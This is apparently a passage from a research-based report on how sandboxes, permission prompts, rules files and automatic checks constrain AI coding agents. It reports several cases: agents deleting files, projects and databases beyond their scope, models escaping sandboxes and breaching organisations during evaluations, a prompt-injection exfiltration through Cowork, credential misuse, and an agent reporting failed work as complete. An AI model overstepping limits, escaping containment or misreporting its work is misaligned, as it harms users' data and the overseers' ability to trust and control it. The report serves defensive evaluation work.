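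Claude Code on the web addresses part of this problem by also checking the request. The git program inside the sandbox has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy verifies that credential, checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the session's assigned branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. In git, deleting a branch on a server is a kind of push, so this check should block an attempt, like the one in Anthropic's incident log, to delete other branches.

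Claude Cowork uses a similar separation on the desktop. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. The user can revoke that token without changing their own login.

An agent on a developer's own machine usually has none of these arrangements, and the default rules of Claude Code and Cursor let it read credential files. The developer can block those files and give the agent a separate, narrower token, such as one that can read a database but not change it. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to production. A developer can use a narrower token only if the service offers one, and PocketOS and Railway disagreed about whether Railway did.

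### What stays exposed inside the boundary

A sandbox applies the same limits to an action whichever of the four causes is behind it. A sandbox limited to the project would have stopped the agent that deleted a home folder while trying to remove a file named "~". It would also stop an agent following planted instructions to delete that folder.

That limit doesn't protect the project itself. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most of the harm stayed inside the project folder, where a sandboxed agent can still overwrite and delete files. A boundary around the project could therefore have prevented at most the 42% that reached outside it, and that share includes stolen secrets that the default reading rules would have left readable. Codex makes git's folder read-only, so the history of committed work survives even if the agent wrecks the current files.

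Files inside the project can also cause harm after the agent has finished, because a sandbox restricts only the agent's processes. Zed warns that code written by an agent may run outside the sandbox later, when the developer builds the project from an ordinary terminal or when the editor's own tools process it.

A sandbox can also leak data through the network destinations it permits. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting every function the domain offers. It now runs a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token.

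The sandbox worked as designed, but the data still got out. Anthropic also concludes that standard components deserve more trust than custom ones, because across its products, components such as gVisor and seccomp held, while the filter it had built itself failed.

An attack can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that relies on what the user asked for has little basis for blocking this, since the instruction came from the user. Network limits and a block on the credential folder would have stopped it. Of the two, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network limits by default, and it prompts the same deceived user to approve any new destination.

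An overeager agent may also try to get out of the sandbox without any attacker involved. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. A sandbox that has contained honest mistakes for a year may therefore not have been tested much against an agent that is looking for a way out.

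How safe bypass mode is in a sandbox depends on what the developer wants to protect. Docker says it is safe in its sandboxes because the boundary doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Guidance from the University of Cambridge is more careful, saying that the same product contains the damage if the developer is worried about the host machine, and that it narrows the ways data can leave. Cambridge's description fits the evidence better, because an agent that runs without permission prompts in a virtual machine can still delete the project files it can write to and misuse any service it can log in to.

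### Limits that aren't where the user thinks they are

A sandbox may also fail to start. If a required program is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Nobody will know the boundary is missing if the user misses the warning or the job runs unattended. An administrator can configure Claude Code not to start in these cases. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* adds that agents' own sandboxes may need system features that are unavailable inside a container, and may then fall back without warning or leave environment variables unprotected.

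Exceptions weaken a sandbox over time, because each folder, domain or tool that a developer exempts to get a build working stays exempt until someone removes the exemption. In Claude Code, an organisation can require the sandbox for everyone, but individual developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside it. The University of Cambridge keeps the list of permitted domains in the project's repository, so that a colleague sees each new domain during review. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a suitable starting point for this practice, which is to block all ordinary outbound connections until a rule allows the destination.

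A project's code can also run before the user has agreed to trust its folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let this happen in Claude Code. It fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before processing the project's settings. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also stop sandboxed commands from editing the harness's own configuration, so that an agent can't remove its own limits.

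On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. These were cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into systems, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would escape its sandbox. But they are a reason for caution about boundaries that nobody has checked. People who test hacking skills have more reason than most to verify a test's boundaries, while a developer who turns on a sandbox for routine work will usually not check its settings.

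With any of these products, a developer can quickly check what the sandbox blocks by asking the agent to write a harmless file outside the project, read a dummy secret and contact a site that isn't on the allowlist, then seeing which attempts fail. Codex also includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox and, on a Mac, can log what the sandbox blocked.

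## Why do developers switch the limits off?

Developers mostly switch limits off to get work done. When a sandbox blocks a test run or build that the task needs, or approval prompts arrive so often that the developer stops reading them, bypass mode ends either problem with one setting.

### Ordinary work that a sandbox blocks

A sandbox permits only listed operations, and development tools depend on many that nobody thought to list. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer reports that the compiler for the programming language Mojo crashed under Codex's default settings on a Mac. The compiler asks the operating system for the processor's cache size, and the sandbox blocked the request, so the agent couldn't compile or format any Mojo code. Reading a cache size is harmless, so the request was in A, the set of acceptable actions, but not in R, the set the agent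 could reach.

The public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, 41 of which involve an ill-fitting sandbox, include similar complaints about much more common tools.

| Work | Harness | What the user reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Running tests** | Codex on a Mac | The sandbox blocked two widely used JavaScript test runners |
| **Building an app** | Codex | The harness asked again about Apple's build tool after the user chose "don't ask again" |
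| **Machine learning** | Codex | The sandbox blocked the graphics processor |
| **Pushing to a server with git** | Claude Code | An exemption from the sandbox didn't cover the login program that git starts |
| **Reviewing code with git** | Codex on a Mac | A read-only sandbox blocked temporary files that the git commands needed |
| **Running any command** | Codex on Windows | Every command failed with an "access denied" error |

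Each row describes one public complaint from before April 2026, and the vendors may have fixed some of these problems since. The complaints show that a sandbox can block some of the most common steps in software work, but not how often this happens.

Some of the friction is deliberate. UT Austin warns students that package installs fail under Codex's default network setting until the user changes it. Codex also keeps the git folder read-only, so the agent can't commit its work without permission. Agents Sandbox's *Why Not Built-in Agent Sandboxes?* lists blocked commits among its complaints and argues that developers have to choose between constant approvals and no protection. The article comes from the makers of a rival product and overstates the case. It describes Codex's network access as all or nothing, although OpenAI's own staff run Codex with some destinations allowed and others blocked.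 It also covers Claude Code's approval prompts but leaves out its sandbox.

Configuration can solve many of these problems, but it takes work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings. OpenAI had the same difficulty when looking for a way to confine Codex on Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the system's native sandbox suits apps whose access needs are known in advance. A coding agent, by contrast, runs shells, package managers, build tools and any other programs it selects for the task.

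### From one rerun to no sandbox

Users can get into the habit of approving requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and runs the tests after each change. The test runner fails in the sandbox, and the harness asks whether to rerun it without restrictions. The user agrees, because the tests are harmless and the agent can't check its work without them. The same question comes up a few minutes later, and approving is still the right choice. By the tenth time, the user approves without reading. If an install script then fails because it tried to change the user's startup files, the harness may ask the same kind of question, and the user is likely to approve that too.

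Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated offers of this kind push users to disable the sandbox entirely. The individual reports support this conclusion. Users who couldn't run the Mac test runners or reach the graphics processor describe turning off all of Codex's protection to get one tool working. Another user asked for finer controls than Codex's default and full-access modes, and another wanted Claude Code to offer approvals that expire after a set time or number of steps.

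Reducing permission prompts can also weaken the sandbox. One user reported that Claude Code ran commands outside the sandbox without prompting because the user had already approved all shell commands.

Until OpenAI built its Windows sandbox, according to Wiesen, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on Full Access mode, in which Codex runs everything without approval or restrictions. Sandboxes are supposed to reduce approval prompts, but Wiesen points out that one with overly tight limits on writing would require constant approval.

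### Prompts that nobody reads

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that Claude Code's original prompts kept developers from starting a large task and walking away, because the agent would soon stop and wait.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These figures don't establish a trend, since Anthropic doesn't say whether they cover the same kinds of users and prompts.

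A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 500 proposes something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they push back when a question seems worth considering.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any shell command. If these are all shares of active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

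An "always allow" rule is easy to forget. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. The user sees fewer prompts and isn't reminded of what now runs without one.

Some people loosen their settings after thinking about it. The UT Austin instructor shows students his own configuration, which approves every shell command except about 20 that he forbids. He explains that he commits and pushes everything he cares about and reviews the agent's changes. He also tells students not to start this way, because the configuration doesn't supply the habits that protect him. Those habits protect source code well, but they wouldn't help with a leaked key or a deleted production database.

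Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% may include users who only stopped the prompts for a single harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran inside a container or virtual machine, where bypass mode is less risky.

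Faults in the harness add unnecessary prompts. Several reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection come from people who kept getting the same question after clicking "allow every time". One Codex user counted 20 to 30 prompts per task in a mode that was supposed to have none. In Claude Code, a file-path error made the harness ignore rules the user had written, and the person who reported it said this pushed users towards bypass mode.

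### What developers say about their own habits

Independent surveys show the same behaviour as Anthropic's data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

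Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%), and the difference could be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate.

Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve carelessly see more go wrong. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make developers read their prompts.

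Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

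Some of this inattention is sensible. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for actions the sandbox contains, but users may carry the habit over to requests that would take the agent outside the sandbox. This possibility complicates the vendors' argument that a sandbox makes people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

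Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. A study would have to show them something dangerous to find out what they actually catch.

### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

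Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's action classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of this table comes from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
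| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, they caught six.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Under the formula for expected harm, a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands prevents only about a seventh of the harm those commands would cause. A reviewer who misses about 95%, as testers did late in a session, prevents about a twentieth.

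With more than a thousand testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to ordinary work. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the post that announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a mistake would do them no harm. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the commands. On the other hand, people who know they are being watched may take more care than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an overeager action is harder to spot because it often looks like a reasonable next step.

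Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish a few testers who read everything from many who each notice one danger in seven. The difference matters to a team deciding who should review an agent's work. The fall from 17% to 5% could also have another explanation. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Randomising the moment of the swap would have ruled this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

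Manual approval would be a weak safeguard even if developers on their own projects were four times as attentive as the testers, because they would still miss nearly half of such commands.

An independent experiment also found that people approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had participants supervise a personal assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results for the 113 participants, people explicitly approved most of these excessive actions. The assistant handled email and travel instead of code, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well developers recognise a dangerous command.

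### When a looser limit protects more

A strict limit that developers switch off can protect less than a looser one they keep on. As a made-up example, suppose a strict sandbox stops 95% of harmful actions while it is on, but developers leave it on for only half of their risky work. It would stop about 48% of harmful actions, while a looser sandbox that stops 70% but stays on for 90% of that work would stop 63%. The result also depends on when developers switch the limit off. The strict sandbox may still stop more harm if they switch it off only for a harmless test run and then turn it back on. But if they switch it off for deployments, which need the network and credentials, they lose its protection during their riskiest work.

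The evidence on why developers switch the limits off is mostly indirect. Some incident reports describe people who removed a protection and then suffered harm that it would have limited. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A Codex user in Full Access mode lost more than 370 gigabytes of files outside the project folder, which the default sandbox would have stopped the agent from deleting. These cases show that the limits had value, but not how often removing them leads to harm.

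Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, even though manual approval seems stricter because a person decides each case.

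This supports the argument only in part. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and all the sessions came from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems flagged the two modes differently. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out bypass mode, so it can't show what happens when users give up on a strict limit altogether.

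According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto loosened a limit by adopting auto mode, because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode's classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Those blocks would not have happened in bypass mode, but Anthropic doesn't report how many engineers had been using bypass mode, or how many stopped.

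Loosening a limit by cutting approval prompts helps only if the prompts for dangerous actions remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of agents under attack, in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The settings for this fatigue are assumptions, and changing them alters which policy does best.

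Leaving users to set the limits themselves may not work. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own standing rules stopped fewer excessive actions than those who approved each action or relied on an automatic reviewer. They set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later.

Sometimes the vendor can loosen a limit with very little downside. In August 2025, a standard Python feature for running several processes at once failed in Codex's Mac sandbox. *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) changed the sandbox's rules to make it work. Developers whose programs use the feature no longer have to turn off the whole sandbox to run them.

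## Do written rules keep an agent within bounds?

Written rules make some out-of-bounds actions less likely, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they reliably prevent any. One advantage over a sandbox is that they never block a test run or a build, so developers have less reason to switch them off. But a rule works only if the agent's model receives it, keeps it in context and applies it correctly.

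### How a rule reaches the model

The harness loads the rules file into the prompt at the start of a session. From then on, the rules are text in the prompt, alongside the user's request, the source code and the output of every command. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, calls this kind of static document the simplest form of memory for an agent. Products use different file names for it, so Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, had to save identical copies under four names to test one set of rules on four products.

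Automatic loading matters because agents rarely look for rules on their own. Dhuri cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs when nothing reminded them to. That count excludes AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically.

A developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model compared each rule with Claude Code's documented controls, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. These figures exclude about a third of the security rules in the files, which the method missed.

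If these figures are roughly right, developers can't replace most of their written security rules with a built-in setting. A rule against reading a particular file can become a deny rule, but a rule against logging personal data is harder to convert because someone or something has to judge which data is personal.

### Rules the agent reads and breaks

The 56 public reports of agents ignoring explicit instructions show that this happens, but not how often. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents working on real repositories and found that the agents followed the instructions in rules files well. According to Dhuri's summary, Sharma's *ContextCov* measured 67.0% compliance when rules were given only in the prompt and 88.3% when checks outside the model enforced the same rules.

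Neither result shows how much harm the rules prevented. An agent would have followed some of the rules without being told, so 67% compliance doesn't mean the rules prevented 67% of the violations.

How much compliance is enough depends on the rule. A reviewer can correct the one file in twenty where an agent breaks a naming convention, but if the agent breaks a ban on deleting shared branches in one cleanup out of twenty, the team loses a branch every few weeks.

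An agent can cite a rule it has just tried to break. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode, a coding agent running a DeepSeek model, sent seven requests to a destructive function on a test service, and a filter blocked them all. In its final message, the agent noted that the rules file required a second person to confirm such a request, and that it didn't have this confirmation.

### Rules that disappear from a long session

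A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation so far with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule is no longer in the text the agent is working from.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complied at first. A summary of the conversation then left out this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

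*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that when real coding sessions were compacted into summaries, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover many details of a task by rereading the code, but a restriction the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

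A team that checks only whether the agent finishes its work would not notice the loss. For models that can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), task scores barely changed when the researchers forced earlier compaction.

The same study found that agents lost more rules as compactions accumulated. If each compaction had, say, a 5% chance of dropping a given rule, the chance of losing that rule within six compactions would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

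The harness can reload a rules file after a compaction, so rules in the file are less likely to be lost than restrictions stated only in the conversation. The code freeze in the Replit case was stated only in the conversation, although nothing in the published accounts shows that a summary dropped it.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from fading, in which the rule is still in the prompt but influences the model less as the surrounding text grows. It cites Gamage, who found that rules about what not to do weaken as a conversation gets longer. Dhuri summarises another study, in which McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. McMillan treats this result as exploratory.

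Loading the file again restores a deleted rule, but a faded rule is already in the prompt, so the harness might have to repeat it closer to the point where the agent acts. Dhuri planned to test repeating rules at every step but never ran that part of the study. *Governance Decay* describes an attack that exploits compaction by influencing the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

### Does it help to state the scope?

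The benchmark of overeager actions by Qu and colleagues tests whether an agent respects limits that the user states for one task.

In the tidy-up task described earlier, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. Three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials backup. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have counted these runs as successes.

The full benchmark has 500 tasks of 24 kinds. The researchers did about 7,500 runs, using six models with Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands. Each task contains traps, which are specific out-of-scope actions that the agent might take.

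In every run, a wrapper around the shell logged sensitive commands, the harness's event stream recorded what its built-in file tools did, and snapshots taken before and after showed which files had changed. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, then determined whether the agent had triggered a trap.

Human reviewers also checked 50 of the runs. The fixed rules flagged all 19 runs that the reviewers considered overeager, and six that the reviewers did not. All six false alarms came from one kind of task, which involved timing errors between programs and had a faulty test. In a repeat of the benchmark, such tasks made up 3% of the total but about 18% of Claude Code's recorded violations, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

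To measure the effect of stated scope, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 hand-picked tasks that differed only in a block of text setting out what the user had authorised. The full benchmark also varied the stated scope, along with several other features of each task. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped.

| Model in Claude Code | 76 tasks, scope stated | 76 tasks, scope removed | Full benchmark, scope stated | Full benchmark, no scope stated |
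|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.6** | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| **MiniMax-M2.7** | 3.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 3.9% | 15.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Claude Code with GLM-4.6 had no overeager runs when the prompt stated the task's scope, and 13 out of 76 when that text was removed. Across the full benchmark, the difference was only about three percentage points, which chance could explain. Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect as an upper limit that applies to tasks especially sensitive to stated scope. That effect is also less stable. When they regenerated the 76 tasks with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 without stated scope overstepped in 6.6% of runs instead of 21.1%.

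Stating the scope helps a lot in some tasks, but the average benefit across varied tasks may be small. Even when told explicitly what was out of scope, Claude Code overstepped in at least one in ten runs on the full benchmark. In one run with such a notice, OpenHands deleted a whole folder as leftover clutter, including a file marked "do not delete".

Qu and colleagues see the 0.0% as a warning to benchmark designers, because an agent that has a list of permitted actions doesn't have to work out the limits itself. For a developer who only wants certain files left alone, an agent that follows the list is good enough.

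These results don't test a rules file directly. A user can name the relevant files in a request for one task, but someone writing a rules file has to cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The closest comparison in the benchmark is a hint in the project's README, the file that introduces the project. With such a hint, Claude Code overstepped in 12.2% of runs with either model, between the rates for stated and unstated scope.

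The choice of product made a larger difference. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which the researchers describe as proceeding by default, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code.

OpenHands' approval prompts can't explain the gap, because the researchers had turned off confirmation prompts in all four products. Something else in the harness might, such as its built-in instructions.

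### A second benchmark reverses the ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from much of the same team, found that OpenHands overstepped most often. It tested the same four products with five models, running each combination 500 times, and classed 19.51% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. The table gives the range across models for each product.

| Product | First benchmark | *SNARE* |
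|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 11.8% to 27.7% | 5.4% to 23.2% |
| **Codex CLI** | 5.4% to 13.8% | 6.4% to 25.8% |
| **Gemini CLI** | 10.0% to 16.9% | 4.8% to 18.4% |
| **OpenHands** | 0.2% to 4.5% | 22.6% to 57.2% |

The two studies used different methods and partly different models. *SNARE* runs more trials of the kinds of task in which an agent has already overstepped, and it adds pressure, such as an urgent deadline or bait files. Its rates therefore measure how often the researchers could provoke overstepping, and the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

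It also defines a violation more broadly, counting any run in which the agent triggers a trap or adds or deletes a file without being asked. The paper acknowledges that this includes changes the user would have been happy with. Traps alone produced much lower rates, averaging between 1.6% and 6.5% over the course of the runs for which this was plotted. Most of the 19.51% therefore probably comes from the file rule. If OpenHands leaves more working files behind than the other products, that alone could have moved it from first place to last.

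The definition also makes it hard to learn how agents respond to a written ban. In 26 tasks, at least 80% of the product and model combinations that attempted the task were recorded as overstepping. Seven of these tasks explicitly forbade the action the trap was meant to detect, and six others explicitly allowed it. An agent can't overstep by doing what the user allowed, so the violations recorded in those six probably reflect extra files or traps that counted the permitted action as a violation. The same faults could affect the seven tasks with bans, so their results may not show that agents ignore bans.

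Some of the violations were serious. When asked to move a database to a new structure, all four products copied live production credentials into a file, so anyone who shared the file would also have shared the password. A safe solution would have referred to the credentials by a variable's name.

In both benchmarks, the harness mattered more than the model. In *SNARE*, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates and the model for 21%; particular combinations of the two accounted for the rest. A team that has tested its rules in one harness can't assume they will work as well in another, even with the same model.

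### A rules file beside a gate

Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with a hard limit, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the runs began. Some runs had no rules file, some had one of about 300 words, and others had a neutral file of similar length with no rules that could be checked. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode then worked in small software projects that tempted them across four boundaries:

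- a service refused a request, while an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job
- the agent's access token had expired, while a more powerful one lay in a file the task didn't need
- text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address
- a file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none

At the first three boundaries, Dhuri could place a gate between the agent and the mock service it was using. The gate compared each request with a fixed list, blocked the forbidden ones and logged the attempts. It did not use a model to make these decisions. The agents' approval prompts and Codex's own sandbox were off.

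| File in the project | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | On | 3 of 45, all blocked |
| **Rules file** | On | 2 of 45, all blocked |
| **Neutral file** | Off | 7 of 45, of which the service itself refused 3 |

The first two groups were supposed to run both with and without the gate, but because of an error in Dhuri's script, they ran only with it. The study therefore can't answer the main question, which was how often an agent with a rules file would have crossed these boundaries without the gate.

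The attempts are still evidence of what the agents would try to do, but there are too few to compare runs with and without a rules file. About 7% of runs without a file included an attempt. At that rate, a study would need more than 600 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rules file that halved attempts. All five attempts behind the gate came from OpenCode, while Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in a combined 60 runs.

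Only the invented-package boundary had no gate in any group, so it allowed a direct comparison. No agent added the package in the 15 runs without a file or the 15 with the rules file. This is not evidence that the rules worked, because there was no bad behaviour for them to prevent.

The stray access token provides the clearest sign that a written rule worked. In all five runs without a file and four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used a token it had found. When the rules file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task, no found token reached the service, though in one run the agent tried to use one and the gate blocked the request. Five runs are very few, but the result deserves a larger test because the PocketOS agent lost a database by making this kind of mistake.

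The rules file didn't make the agents more likely to ask for confirmation before a destructive action. They asked in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it.

The study also depends heavily on Dhuri, who wrote the rules, tasks and hidden tests, scored the results alone and ran each combination once. Others can check the work using the published transcripts and a list of departures from the plan. The gate had a perfect record partly because Dhuri knew in advance which requests to forbid, whereas a team cannot list a dangerous function it has never considered.

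### Rules the agent follows too far

An agent can also do damage by obeying a rule. In the main part of Dhuri's study, four agents built features for small web applications, and hidden tests checked the results. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of these tests without a rules file but only 67.7% with one. With the neutral file it passed every test, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

Two of the rules conflicted in these tasks. One required the agent to do exactly what the task asked and nothing more. The other covered operations that a program might retry, such as payments, and required each request to carry a unique key so that a repeated request wouldn't charge a customer twice. Codex CLI applied this requirement to parts of the applications where the task hadn't asked for it. The hidden tests didn't send a key, so the new code rejected their requests.

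The file also told the agent to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement, which makes Codex CLI's choice defensible. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view that the task should take priority. The other three agents also put the task first, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The loss came from six of Codex CLI's twelve projects, each small enough for one wrong reading to fail many tests.

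In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it wrote passed because they were based on its own reading of the rules. A user who relied on the agent's report would have seen no sign of a problem.

Codex CLI left the acceptable solution space, A, by following a written rule, so a more obedient model wouldn't solve the problem.

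Outdated rules can have a similar effect. According to Dhuri's summary, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated rules file over the project's actual code in about 90% of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

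### Effects on task success and cost

Rules files have no consistent effect on how well agents complete ordinary tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several agents on two sets of repository tasks and found that the files didn't significantly improve performance. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to test and explore the code more thoroughly. According to Dhuri, this extra work increased tool calls and cost.

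Other studies disagree about how rules files affect agents' success and efficiency. By Dhuri's account, Khatri found no measurable difference in correctness, while Zhang and colleagues found that rules files helped agents complete tasks. Lulla and colleagues found that the files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced. The files' contents could account for some of the disagreement, since a file that explains how to build a project may save an agent some searching, while one that demands extra tests adds work.

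In Dhuri's study, the rules file raised Claude Code's cost for a three-step task from about 78 cents to 81 cents. Using the neutral file cost about as much, which suggests that the increase came from the extra text and not from following the rules.

These studies of success and cost mostly tested whether agents produced working code. They didn't measure whether the files prevented harm, so a file that makes no difference to task success could still be worth a few cents if one of its rules protects a shared branch.

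## Can automatic checks steer the agent while it works?

Automatic checks can help steer an agent to follow rules that a program can test. In the experiments so far, they worked better than the same rules given only as text. After the agent edits a file, a check runs and the model receives its message like any other tool output. The message gives the model a specific fault to correct, often with a file name and line number.

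Developers have used most of these checks, including linters, for decades. A type checker analyzes the code without running it to find out whether each function receives the kind of value it expects. If an agent changes a function's inputs, the type checker lists the calls that no longer match. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. An agent can act on the results of all these checks within seconds of an edit.

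### Hooks before and after a tool call

An agent may follow an instruction in its rules file to run a linter, but a hook makes the harness run it every time. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how Claude Code handles a shell command. When the model requests one, the harness first passes the request to any hook that matches that kind of tool call. If the hook's script returns a refusal with a reason, the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason, much as it does when an action classifier refuses a call. If the script returns nothing, the ordinary permission checks still apply.

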